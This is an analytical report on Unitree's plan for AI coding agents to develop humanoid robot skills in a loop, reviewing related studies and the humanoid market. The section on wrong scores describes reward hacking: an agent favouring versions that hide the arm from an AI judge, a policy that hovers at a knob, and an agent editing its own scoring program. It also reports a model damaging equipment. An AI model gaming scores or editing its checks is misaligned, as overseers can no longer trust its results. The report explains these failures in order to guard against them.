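**Better foundation models.** Whenever AI companies release a stronger model, Unitree can put it into the loop and get better code without doing the research itself. This is the most convincing of the four reasons. GPT-6 Astra's 25-fold gain over GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo shows how large the improvement can be. But Agibot and other rivals can buy the same models, so better models would speed up the whole industry and might not give Unitree a lead.

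Wang said people are very inefficient at using data by hand, and that the loop could draw on many kinds of data, including recordings of real robots and people. An AI model could sort and label recordings faster than a person, but it couldn't recover information that nobody recorded, such as how hard a hand pressed on a cup.

As Unitree puts more robots to work, it should get more test data and more ways of measuring success. The company has an advantage here because it makes so many robots. But the feedback helps only if the robots do useful jobs and the recordings reach Unitree.

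**Accumulated skills.** Wang wants skills to accumulate over days and months, so that Unitree doesn't develop a skill one day and waste it the next. This would be fairly easy with a library of separate skills but harder with a single model for all of them, because Unitree would have to keep retesting the old skills after teaching it new ones. At 50 attempts per skill and two minutes per attempt, a full retest would take about 33 robot-hours for 20 skills and about 167 for 100.

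The four reasons could reinforce each other. Better models would produce better skills, which would make robots useful to more customers, and those robots would supply more data. But the cycle has to start with robots good enough for customers to use, and in August Unitree was still holding back from large-scale deployment.

### What Unitree hasn't disclosed

Wang's speeches and the reports of them explain the idea but leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge it:

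- which AI models search for papers, write the code and score the tests
- which simulation software the system uses
- how many robots it runs on, and which tasks they attempt
- how many rounds it has completed without an engineer stepping in
- how often people check the AI's scores
- how much success rates or development times have improved

36Kr similarly concludes that the system's training efficiency, ability to transfer skills and real-world success rate are still unproven. *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026), by Cheng Yu of China Daily, says that, "if successful", the system could shorten development by moving part of the programming, simulation and testing from engineers to AI.

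电子产品世界's version of the August speech calls the coding agent "Copilot", the name of a Microsoft product. This is probably a mistake rather than a clue about the software, because 雷峰网's version has "Coding" in the same place, which sounds similar and fits the sentence better.

The idea is plausible despite the lack of results. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 463* that Nvidia researchers have built ENPIRE, software that puts physical robots through a similar cycle of experiments.

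### One round with a drawer

The following example of one round is invented, including all the numbers. A G1 has to open a kitchen drawer by pulling a small round knob.

1. Engineers define success as opening the drawer at least 20 centimetres within 30 seconds. They limit the pulling force to 25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2.5-kilogram bag of flour, and store the scoring program where the coding agent can't edit it.
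2. An AI model finds several papers on opening doors and drawers, and an open-source training program.
3. The coding agent adapts the program. Its reward function gives points for reaching the knob, closing the fingers around it and moving the drawer.
4. Several thousand simulated robots practise at the same time. After a few hours, the policy opens the simulated drawer in 96% of attempts.
5. A real G1 makes 50 attempts. A small motor closes the drawer after each one, so nobody has to stand beside it.
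6. An AI model watches the videos and counts 31 successes. A person checks them and finds two in which the drawer opened only halfway. The correct score is 29 out of 50, or 58%.

In 14 of the 21 failures, the robot's fingers slipped off the knob. They almost never slipped in simulation, so the coding agent concludes that the simulated knob was too easy to grip. It makes that knob more slippery, changes the code so the robot squeezes harder before it pulls, and retrains the policy. The new version opens the real drawer in 39 of 50 attempts, or 78%.

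If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of ten or more successes only about 4% of the time, so the change probably helped. The improvement came entirely from the real tests, since the 96% result in simulation had not revealed the problem.

Later rounds would be harder. Once the robot has mostly stopped slipping, the remaining failures have many causes, and fixing any one of them raises the success rate by only a few points.

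### How much faster could development become?

A coding agent can speed up only the part of the work that it does. If coding makes up a share *c* of the development cycle and becomes *k* times faster, the speed-up of the whole cycle is

1 ÷ [(1 − *c*) + *c*/*k*].

If coding takes half the cycle and becomes ten times faster, the whole cycle runs about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)). Even instant coding would only double the cycle's speed.

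The table applies this to an imaginary ten-day cycle. Each row keeps the improvements from the row above.

| Change | Coding (days) | Simulation (days) | Real tests (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1× |
| Coding is ten times faster | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 1.8× |
| Simulation is also ten times faster | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.7 | 2.7× |
| Five robots share the real tests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 7.7× |

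Faster coding therefore increases the physical tests' share of the cycle from 30% originally to 81% in the third row.

Software developers can often test a change within seconds. When a robot fails to grasp an object, developers may have to collect new data and then spend days on retraining and redeployment, according to 模速空间's *模速WOW时刻* (2026), a promotional article about a start-up with its own automated research system. If each round took three days, the loop could complete only about 120 rounds a year, however quickly the agent wrote its code.

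The calculation may underestimate the benefit, because the agent can work all night and try ideas that engineers would never have had time for. But a loop that runs twice as fast might make no more progress than a human team if the agent chooses worse experiments.

### How many tests does a small improvement need?

A robot can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a new version can look better by luck. The number of attempts needed to rule out luck rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller.

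Imagine that the current version opens a drawer 80% of the time and the new one 85%. Engineers choose a test with two common properties. If the versions are really equal, it will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time (the significance level). If the five-point difference is real, it will detect it 80% of the time (the power). For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version then needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² attempts.

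The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. With 80% and 85%, the formula gives

7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 900.

At two minutes per attempt, including the time to reset the drawer, that is 30 robot-hours for each version. Testing both takes 60.

| True improvement | Attempts per version | Time on one robot | Time on five robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 36 | 1.2 hours | 14 minutes |
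| 80% to 90% | About 200 | 6.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 80% to 85% | About 900 | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| 80% to 82% | About 6,000 | 200 hours | 40 hours |

The loop should therefore be most useful early on, when a robot is bad at a task and a good idea makes a large difference. Progress would become harder to measure as the robot approached the reliability that customers want.

Running robots in parallel is the simplest remedy, and Unitree is well placed to do it because it builds the robots itself. Five G1s would cost a customer 495,000 yuan (about $75,000) at the starting price. Each robot would need to test the old and new code equally often. If a robot with a looser wrist tested only the new code, the results would partly reflect the wrist. Parallel testing would shorten each round, but the agent would still have to wait for the results before deciding what to try next.

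More informative scores might also reduce the number of attempts the coding agent needs. For example, a record of how far the drawer opened, in centimetres, gives it more information than a pass or fail. The agent also doesn't need strong evidence for every small decision. It can pursue a promising idea after 50 attempts, provided that a larger test takes place before anyone relies on the result.

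That larger test matters because the loop may compare many versions at once. If the agent writes 20 versions that all succeed 80% of the time, and the robot tries each one 50 times, the luckiest will score about 90% on average. An agent that kept the version with the highest score would record a ten-point improvement when nothing had improved. Testing that version again on new attempts would reveal the mistake.

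Better simulation could reduce the physical work much further by ruling out bad versions early. Testing all 20 versions 50 times each would take 33 robot-hours. If simulation could reliably identify the best five, testing only those would take a little over eight. But the simulation has to rank the versions correctly. If the simulated knob is too easy to grip, a quick, light pull may score higher than it should, and the careful version that would have worked best in a real kitchen may be discarded.

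World models might eventually make better simulators because they learn how real objects behave from recordings. The research group OpenDriveLab (2026) reports that world models improved robots' performance at dexterous real-world tasks by 35% to 45%. This is encouraging for Unitree because its WMA-0 model can also generate simulated interactions, but OpenDriveLab's result came from a different system.

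### What happens when the scores are wrong?

Everything in the loop depends on the scores. An AI model can review thousands of test videos, but it may miss a half-open drawer or a cracked plate, especially if the robot's arm blocks the view.

Random errors in judging mostly make testing slower. For example, if an AI judge recognises 95% of real successes but also passes 10% of failures, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would score 78%, and one that succeeds 85% of the time would score about 82%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.25, so detecting it takes nearly 1,400 attempts per version instead of about 900.

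Errors that always favour the same behaviour are more dangerous, because the loop will reinforce that behaviour. If the judge tends to pass any video in which the arm hides the drawer, a version that keeps its arm in front of the camera will get a high score. The coding agent can arrive at such a version without intending to deceive, because it keeps the changes that raise the score.

The same thing can happen inside the simulation when the reward function is badly designed. Suppose that an attempt lasts 200 steps. The robot earns 0.1 points for every step in which its hand is near the knob, and 5 points for opening the drawer, which ends the attempt. A robot that reaches the knob at step 40 and opens the drawer at step 60 gets

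20 × 0.1 + 5 = 7 points.

A robot that reaches the knob at step 40 and simply stays there until the end gets

160 × 0.1 = 16 points.

If a robot learning to open a drawer were rewarded for the time its hand spends near the knob, reinforcement learning would teach it to hold its hand there and never pull. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task. The engineer can correct this by rewarding the hand's progress towards the knob instead. Other cases are harder to find, such as a policy that exploits an error in the simulated physics to push a finger through the front of the drawer.

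Here the real robot is a useful check, since a finger can't pass through real wood. People are also a useful check, because someone who watches a robot hover beside a closed drawer will see at once that it has failed. This supports Wang's argument in August for human scoring. In October he described people occasionally ticking a box, which is less reassuring. Occasional checks would be enough if they covered a random sample of successes as well as the failures, but not if they covered only the cases the AI flagged as doubtful.

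A developer can also make the scoring independent of the coding agent. A sensor on the drawer can measure how far it opened, without relying on video. The final test can use drawers the agent has never encountered. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the program that scores it, because editing it might be the easiest way to raise the score. Wang has not said whether Unitree does any of these things.

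### Why contact is hard to simulate

The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. For some skills, it is no longer a serious obstacle. In August 2026, a team led by Zhao Mingguo at Tsinghua University published a study of football-playing humanoids in *Science Robotics*. The team trained the policies entirely in simulation and ran them on real robots without further adjustment. The robots scored about 90% of their shots from the attacking end of the pitch, according to 财经网's *加速进化机器人登顶Science Robotics人形机器人特刊* (2026), which is publicity for the company that made the robots.

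The team addressed the gap mainly by training the policy to cope with poor vision. A running robot's camera shakes, sunlight can make the ball hard to see, and opponents block the view. The researchers reproduced these problems in simulation and gave the policy the last second of observations, or 50 frames, so it could estimate the ball's position even when the latest image was poor. This reduced the error in the estimated position by 46%.

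However, kicking a ball tolerates more simulation error than opening a drawer, because the foot touches the ball only for an instant. Opening a drawer requires steady contact, and a small error in the simulated friction can make the attempt fail.

When two fingers pinch a smooth knob, the strongest pull they can make before slipping is roughly

2 × friction coefficient × squeezing force.

The friction coefficient measures how well the surfaces grip each other. In the drawer example, the robot might squeeze with 15 newtons. If the simulated coefficient is 0.6, the fingers can pull with up to 18 newtons, more than enough for a drawer that needs 12. If the real coefficient is 0.4, they can pull with only 12, so a little grease or a slightly crooked grip makes them slip. Squeezing with 20 newtons would raise the limit to 16 and prevent the slip for this knob.

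Developers often train a policy on a range of conditions because they can't measure every surface. The simulated knob might have a friction coefficient of 0.3 in one attempt and 0.7 in the next. A policy that can handle the whole range is more likely to work on a real knob, but it may squeeze too hard or move too slowly because it must also work on the most slippery surface. Squeezing too hard is a bigger problem with a soft object, such as a ripe peach, than with a metal knob.

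The self-evolving loop could help with this, because every real test provides evidence about what the simulation got wrong. The coding agent could adjust the friction until simulated failures resembled the real ones, as it did with the drawer. This is the best argument for Wang's hope that the loop will help close the gap between model and robot. But a correction learned from one knob may not apply to a fridge door or a wet glass. The agent may also misidentify the cause of a failure, since a loose grip, a camera error and a weak motor can all make a hand slip.

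### How safe are the tests?

Each round of the loop runs new code on a real robot, and some of that code may come from open-source projects that nobody at Unitree has read closely. Bad code can make a 35-kilogram G1 fall over or swing the arm of a 70-kilogram H2 into someone.

The large number of attempts makes even rare accidents likely. If one attempt in 1,000 ends in a dangerous fall or collision, 900 attempts have a 59% chance of including at least one. Even after 900 attempts without an accident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 300.

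Simulation catches some dangerous code before it reaches a robot, but it is least reliable when the robot touches things, which is also when the robot can do damage. GPT-6 Astra did damage equipment in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

In the loop Wang has described, people set rules and constraints, the code runs in simulation first, and people can take part in judging the results. These features could make the loop safer, but he did not present them as safety measures or say what the constraints are. They might limit the robot's force and speed, or only specify which tools the agent should use. Unitree's separate system for turning speech into movement checks each generated movement before sending it to the robot. A similar check would make sense in the loop, but Wang hasn't said it has one.

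Simate, the start-up in 模速空间's article, explains more clearly who decides what. Its AI agents carry out low-risk experiments that are easy to check, while high-risk steps go back to a human researcher, who also sets the physical safety limits. This is the company's own description, but Unitree has not published one this detailed.

The most dependable protections would be outside the code the agent writes. A separate controller, which the agent could not access, could cut the power when a joint moved too fast or pushed too hard. A harness could catch a falling robot, and a fence could keep people out of reach. These measures would slow the tests a little and might prevent some useful experiments, such as having a robot hand an object to a person. But they would also let Unitree run robots overnight with much less risk, which matters because the loop needs many hours of testing to detect small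 improvements.

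## Has AI already improved robots in this way?

AI coding agents have already improved robots through cycles much like the one Unitree plans. In the closest example, an agent developed code for a pair of robot arms in simulation, then adapted it over five real trials per task. The arms then succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts. But most of the evidence comes from arms at a workstation, not from humanoids, and people still had to prepare the tests or reset the scene.

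### Rewards written by AI

In *Eureka* (2023), researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write reward functions for simulated robots. They trained a policy on each one with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then used the training statistics to revise the most successful reward functions, and the cycle repeated.

These reward functions did at least as well as human-written ones on every task in a set called Isaac, and on 15 of 20 tasks in a set that tests dexterity. Most were only weakly correlated with the human-written versions, so GPT-4 was probably not just copying familiar solutions. Those from the older GPT-3.5 did worse but still matched the human-written ones on most of the Isaac tasks.

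*DrEureka* (2024) applied the method to real robots. The language model also set how much conditions such as friction varied during training. One result was a four-legged robot that balanced and walked on a yoga ball, a task for which no human-designed training set-up existed. But the language model revised its work only in simulation, before the real robot was used, so failures on the real robot never led to a new reward function.

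### AI that runs the whole simulation

Besides writing a reward function, engineers have to install the simulator, build the task in it, connect the training program and adjust its settings, which can take days or weeks. In *HARBOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave all of this to a team of AI agents. Each stage ends with an automatic check, such as whether a command moves the simulated arm to the right place. If the check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the system requests human help.

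The researchers tested HARBOR on four tasks: stacking cubes, putting an object in a drawer, lifting a box with two arms and grasping with a robotic hand. They repeated the tasks in four simulators and ran each of the 16 resulting policies ten times on a real robot. The table gives the average over the four tasks.

| Simulator | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| IsaacLab | 95% | 28 of 40 (70%) |
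| Genesis | 91% | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| ManiSkill | 88% | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| MJLab | 34% | 3 of 40 (8%) |

On average, success rates fell by about 25 to 30 percentage points between simulation and reality, whichever simulator the agents used. The drop was larger for the box-lifting policy from MJLab, which succeeded every time in simulation but only twice in ten real attempts. The IsaacLab version, also perfect in simulation, succeeded eight times. A perfect simulated score is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work on a real robot until someone has tested the simulator itself.

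HARBOR also did much better than Eureka on long tasks. With the same AI model and amount of time, HARBOR's policy stacked three cubes in 88.5% of simulated attempts, while Eureka's never did. Part of that advantage came from general advice on designing rewards that people had given HARBOR. Its agents used the advice to reward stacking in stages, with each stage counting only once the previous one was complete.

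The automatic checks also helped. On a simpler task, pushing a cube, HARBOR completed 48 of 50 stages with the checks and 41 without them. Without the checks, it also missed a fault in the software that draws the scene. An ordinary coding agent completed 29 stages and used about $182 in model fees, compared with about $71 for HARBOR with the checks.

HARBOR automates less of the work with real robots than Unitree plans to. People supplied recordings of real movements so that the agents could match the simulator to them, gave feedback on how much to vary the conditions, and did much of the work of installing the policies.

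Evidence on walking, Unitree's speciality, is thinner. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent ran fourteen waves of experiments on a simulated four-legged robot. It changed reward terms, started training runs and stopped the bad ones, while a person set the general direction. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.5 to help design rewards for several gaits but had not yet tested the results on a real robot.

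### Agents that experiment on real robots

Nvidia's *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses real robots in the cycle from the start. The team built eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. The work had two phases.

In the first phase, people helped the agents build the test. For a task such as fastening a zip tie, someone recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the scoring had to be. The agent then wrote a program that checked from two camera angles whether the strap had passed through the head. Agents also wrote programs that put the objects back after each attempt. After this phase, the agents could use these programs but not change them.

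In the second phase, the agents worked without people. Each one read research papers, formed a hypothesis, changed the training code, ran the new policy on its robot and studied the recordings. The agents shared their code, so a good idea at one station could spread to the others.

The resulting policies reached a success rate of 99% on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. That figure counts an attempt as successful if the robot manages the task within eight tries. If every try had the same chance and did not affect the next, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would be enough:

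1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ ≈ 0.99.

The robots may have done much better than 44% on a single try, but readers can't tell from the headline figure. The ability to recover from a failed try is valuable in its own right as long as the failure does no harm, so eight tries are acceptable with a pin but not with a full glass of water.

Much of the progress on the pin task came from one change, a training term that kept the policy close to demonstrated movements. It raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while two later changes added 1.3 and 0.9 points. Unitree should expect its gains to shrink in the same way.

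Tests on the real robot also revealed differences between the agents that did not appear in simulation. All three coding agents in the study learned to push the T-shaped block in simulation by writing control code, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and contact vary between attempts.

Adding robots sped up the work less than Unitree might hope. Going from one station to eight cut the block task from about five hours to two and the pin task from more than 90 minutes to about 40, a speedup of only two to two and a half times. Agents in the larger team spent more time reading each other's results, so their robots stood idle more often, and the team's AI token use grew faster than the number of robots. A single agent that divided one large test among eight robots might lose less time, but Xiao and colleagues did not set up the fleet that way.

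The arms could run unattended largely because of protections outside the policy. The gripper's force was limited, so a misaligned pin made it stall instead of breaking something, and any movement outside a safe region ended the attempt.

### Simulation as a way to save real trials

Unitree's loop uses both simulation and real tests, and the best evidence for that combination comes from Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*. Their coding agent doesn't train a neural network. It writes a toolbox, which consists of code for seeing and moving and a written guide to using it. For each new task, a language model writes a short program that calls the toolbox. The method works as follows:

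1. The agent builds a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph, a list of the objects and a library of 3D shapes.
2. It invents tasks in the simulation to find weaknesses in the toolbox. It repairs one weakness at a time and repeats old tasks to make sure that they still work.
3. The real robot attempts the task once.
4. The agent replays the same attempt in simulation. If the simulated robot behaves differently, the agent corrects the simulation.
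5. The agent writes several possible repairs, tests them in simulation and chooses one for the next real attempt.

The robot goes through steps 3 to 5 five times, which takes about ten minutes of robot time per task.

After this practice, the arms put four plates into a container in 10 of 10 attempts, folded a towel in 8 of 10, and scanned and packed two objects in 8 of 10. That is 26 successes in 30 attempts, so the true success rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%. None of the four competing methods succeeded more than three times in 30 attempts.

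One of those competitors was ENPIRE's method, which Hu and colleagues rebuilt and limited to the same five real trials. The comparison shows how much simulation can achieve when real trials are scarce. ENPIRE's agents normally practise for hours, so SimEX might not win if both had plenty of robot time.

The researchers also tested which parts of the method produced the gain. They used a second simulator, with different physics, as a stand-in for the real robot, and ran seven barcode-scanning tasks hundreds of times. The full method succeeded 85% of the time. Success fell to 58% when the agent made repairs without first trying them in simulation, and to 24% when it skipped the invented practice tasks in step 2.

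These tests also bear on Wang's argument that each new foundation model will improve Unitree's loop. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised success from 67% to 82%, a useful gain, but small compared with the 25-fold improvement when the same two models controlled simulated arms directly. A weaker model can apparently make up some of the difference if it can test and correct its ideas.

SimEX still needed a person to reset the scene between real trials, and the researchers tried it on only one kind of robot. Its success at handling objects also doesn't show that it would work for balance, which Unitree would normally train a neural network to control.

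Coding agents can also redesign the robot's body, which Unitree's loop, as Wang describes it, would not change. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), agents designed robots and proposed corrections to the simulator after watching videos of the physical robots. The system accepted a correction only if it passed an automatic check. People built every robot and judged every physical test.

### Do the improvements add up?

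Wang wants skills to accumulate over months. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *ASPIRE*. Their system records what happens at each step of a robot's program, so the coding agent can find the step that failed. In one simulated task, a robot saw a radio on a table but couldn't reach it. The records showed that the program kept choosing a place to stand that was too close to the table. The agent made the robot approach from other angles, and the robot picked up the radio.

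The agent then recorded the lesson in a short guide that described the symptom, when the guide applies and what to do. A fresh agent had to reproduce the success before the guide could enter a shared library. With guides from 90 earlier tasks, the system succeeded in 31% of attempts at longer tasks it had never practised, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent that was allowed to retry.

Some lessons from simulation also helped on a real robot. An agent needed less effort to program a real pair of arms when it had guides from a simulated single arm of a different make. In another test, GPT-6 Astra learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with the real arms and became more efficient with practice.

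*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics* (Wang Jiaming, 2026) reports the most discouraging result. Its system ran for 123 rounds over several weeks, but the robot never completed its main task, which was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a simulated fridge in about fifteen steps. Agents wrote all the robot code, and people could repair only the testing software.

The agents did make real discoveries. When the robot couldn't see the condiments, they obtained a model for choosing viewpoints, fixed a fault in the planning software and taught the robot to look around. But three problems kept such improvements from adding up:

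- **The wrong kind of fix.** The robot's vision software could find shelves but didn't understand "top shelf". The agents tried to make up for this with geometric rules, and ended up with about 3,000 lines of code and 33 adjustable thresholds that still failed from new viewpoints. A vision-language model would have suited the problem better. The agents eventually installed some, but the robot never used them.
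- **Too little practice at later steps.** The robot usually failed early, so nearly all the accepted changes concerned perception, the first step. The agents had few chances to improve the rest.
- **Faulty scoring.** The test for reaching an object checked whether the robot was inside an imaginary sphere, so the agents taught it to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. On an easier task, many of the few successes came from objects that happened to fall into the sink.

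People repaired the testing software about twice for every agent-made change that passed. If Unitree's loop needed repairs as often, engineers would spend less time writing robot code and more time correcting the tests. This was one long experiment in simulation with no control group, so it can't show how common these problems are, but it suggests that long household jobs will be much harder to improve automatically than the short tasks in most studies.

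*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent trains, tests and improves robot policies while the operator is away. In the one series of policies that Yu measured, the agent did not pick better versions than a human did.

None of this is yet recursive self-improvement. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for that in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. Lessons from earlier repairs must help the system make better repairs, and the improved system must then use its gains to improve itself again. They found studies in which robots performed better, learned later tasks faster or got a better training procedure, but none that isolated a gain due to recursion.

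The model underlying most coding agents in this field doesn't change. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), for example, the agents revise the robot's tools and instructions while the model stays fixed. *CaP-X* (2026) trained the coding model itself by reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks. A real robot arm running the trained model's code lifted a cube in 84% of attempts and stacked cubes in 76%. But a model that writes better code for stacking cubes isn't necessarily better at training the next coding model.

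### Robots that learn from their own practice

A robot can also improve without AI rewriting its development process. As early as 2016, researchers trained a robot on tens of thousands of its own attempts to grasp objects. In such work, the robot's policy changes but the learning procedure stays the same.

Physical Intelligence applied this approach to a large VLA in *π\*0.6* (2025). Its method, RECAP, starts from demonstrations and adds the robot's own attempts, including corrections that people make when the robot goes wrong. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from any moment in an attempt how well it will turn out. The system can then use these predictions to label each movement by whether it did better than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation.

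Suppose the robot is halfway to a mug and usually goes on to pick it up. If it now pushes the mug towards the edge of the table, the predicted result gets worse and the movement is labelled poor. If it shifts its hand and gets a secure grip, the movement is labelled good. The policy trains on both movements and their labels, so it learns to tell them apart. When the robot is working, the software sets the policy to produce movements like those labelled good.

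This makes failures useful, whereas a model that simply copied every recording would copy the mistakes too.

But practice alone has limits. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra data from a robot's own attempts brought only modest gains, which levelled off and sometimes reversed. A robot may keep collecting examples of grasps it already makes well. Newer systems try to store the lessons outside the policy. PlayWorld uses recordings of contact to correct a world model, in which the policy can then practise. Zetta keeps the policy fixed and adds programs that detect failures and recover from them, so far in simulation.

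Reinforcement learning on the real robot could fit inside Unitree's loop. ENPIRE's agents could choose it as one of their methods, and they adjusted its settings themselves. In that arrangement, the policy learns from the robot's practice while the agent improves how the robot practises.

### Are AI companies already doing this?

Wang is confident in the loop partly because he thinks the leading AI companies may have models that largely improve themselves this year or next. The available figures show that AI does a substantial share of the research but does not run it alone.

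OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance is still uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of jobs writing code to run finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

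METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar evidence when it spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

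One case is closer to what Wang describes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports on a system called A-Evolve-Training, which handled the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human help. The system chose the data, started the runs and decided which changes to keep. The resulting model came close to the best human entry on a public leaderboard.

Much of this skill also applies to training robots. An agent that can detect when a chatbot's training run has gone wrong can do the same for a simulated G1.

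The conditions that make software research so fast carry over much less well to robotics. A failed software test usually identifies the error, is easy to repeat and breaks nothing. Luo and colleagues point out that a robot's sensors can register the wrong result, each trial takes time and wears out parts, and restoring an old version of the code doesn't repair a damaged object. METR's doubling also concerns tasks with clear answers, whereas in robotics someone first has to build a test that gives a clear answer.

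The AI companies' experience is therefore good evidence that Unitree's agents will write useful code, but weak evidence that its robots will improve as fast as AI models.

### Which stages of Unitree's loop have worked?

Researchers have shown that every stage can work, at least for robot arms. The table gives the strongest example of each.

| Stage of the loop | Evidence | What people still did |
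|---|---|---|
| Searching research | Xiao and colleagues: agents read papers and tested ideas from them | Set the goal and wrote the agents' instructions |
| Writing control code | Hu and colleagues: agents wrote code for plates, towels and barcodes | Supplied the basic commands for moving the arms |
| Training in simulation | Li and colleagues: agents built tasks, wrote rewards and trained policies | Specified the tasks and gave advice on rewards |
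| Testing on a real robot | Xiao and colleagues: eight stations ran without supervision | Helped to build the resets and safety limits |
| Scoring the result | Xiao and colleagues: agents wrote the scoring programs | Recorded examples of success and failure |
| Revising after real tests | Hu and colleagues: five real trials led to 26 successes in 30 | Reset the scene after each trial |

None of these studies combines all the stages. HARBOR trains neural policies in simulation but leaves much of the real deployment to people. ENPIRE's robots practise unattended, but its real experiments don't use a simulator to choose between ideas. SimEX corrects its simulator from real trials but writes programs instead of training policies. Unitree would have to combine these abilities and then keep the system improving across many tasks over many months, which is where Wang Jiaming's agents got stuck.

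AI would also have to improve humanoids in this way, and that work has only begun. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes RAX, a coding agent that learns by trial and error and turns its successes into programs for several kinds of robot, including humanoids. *InterEvolve* (2026) evolves reward programs for humanoids that handle objects while moving around.

Resetting the scene may be the hardest stage to transfer. An arm at a workstation can pull a pin out of its hole and start again. But a G1 that fails to tidy a room may have to get up off the floor, find a mug and put it back on the table, which is nearly as difficult as the task it is trying to learn.

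## What keeps humanoid robots out of paid work?

Humanoid robots do little paid work because they are slower than people at most jobs and need people to supervise them, so each task usually costs more than if a person did it. The main exceptions are short, repetitive jobs such as loading and unloading machines, and several of the robots that do these jobs roll on wheels instead of walking.

### Which obstacles has Wang named?

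In August 2026 Wang named two commercial obstacles: low efficiency and the need to retrain robots for every new task. He said the difficulty of adapting to new tasks was holding back the whole industry, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A factory that changes its product has to wait while someone retrains the robot, whereas an experienced worker may need only a few minutes' instruction.

By 22 October, Wang was talking more about what would follow once robots could adapt. He told CCTV that robots still had to get better at touching objects and coping with errors, but that manufacturers should prepare to build far more of them. In his keynote that day, he said commercial services would adopt robots sooner than homes or industry, according to STAR Market Daily's *王兴兴：物理AI已看到被击穿的迹象* (2026).

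In June 2025, Wang expected industry and commerce to be the first to adopt humanoids. He told the Summer Davos forum in Tianjin that he hoped AI-powered humanoids would enter factories in 2026 and might even enter households on a large scale by then, according to Geopolitechs' *Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing on Robotics, Industrial Challenges, and Growth* (2025). Humanoids have since entered some factories but have been tried in homes only on a small scale. Wang also said at the forum that a company could lose heavily by pushing into a market before its technology was ready. That may be why Unitree has sold mainly to researchers and performers.

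### Who buys humanoids now?

Over 60% of the more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performance, research and data production, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). Service and guidance made up about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Manufacturing, warehousing and logistics together accounted for about 4,000 robots.

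The market is changing more slowly than a comparison with last year suggests. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of deployments in 2025. Counterpoint's 60% figure excludes service and guidance robots. Because IDC counted guided tours, a closer comparison adds those robots, which raises Counterpoint's figure to about 80%.

Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global (SAG), seems to contradict this. It put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments in the first half, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Both firms can be right if SAG counts robots rented out to dance as commercial. Counterpoint's figures are more useful here because they separate factory work from stage performances.

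Unitree's customers fit the general pattern. In the opening statement of its prospectus, Unitree describes its robots' users as universities, research institutes, technology companies and developers. Counterpoint also places the G1's advantage in research and education, and its account of factory deployments names Agibot, Galbot and UBTech but not Unitree. Zhang (2026) reports in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* that Unitree's humanoids brought in 868 million yuan in 2025. The company shipped 5,511 of them, which works out to about 157,500 yuan (some $23,000) each.

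Dancing is also paid work, and robots that do it now rent for $440 to $600 a day in China, down from about $1,500 last year. At those rates, a G1 at its starting price of about $15,000 would earn back its price in 25 to 34 days of bookings, before transport and staff. None of the factory jobs described below comes close to that payback time. But the fall in rents suggests that there are already more dancing robots than customers want.

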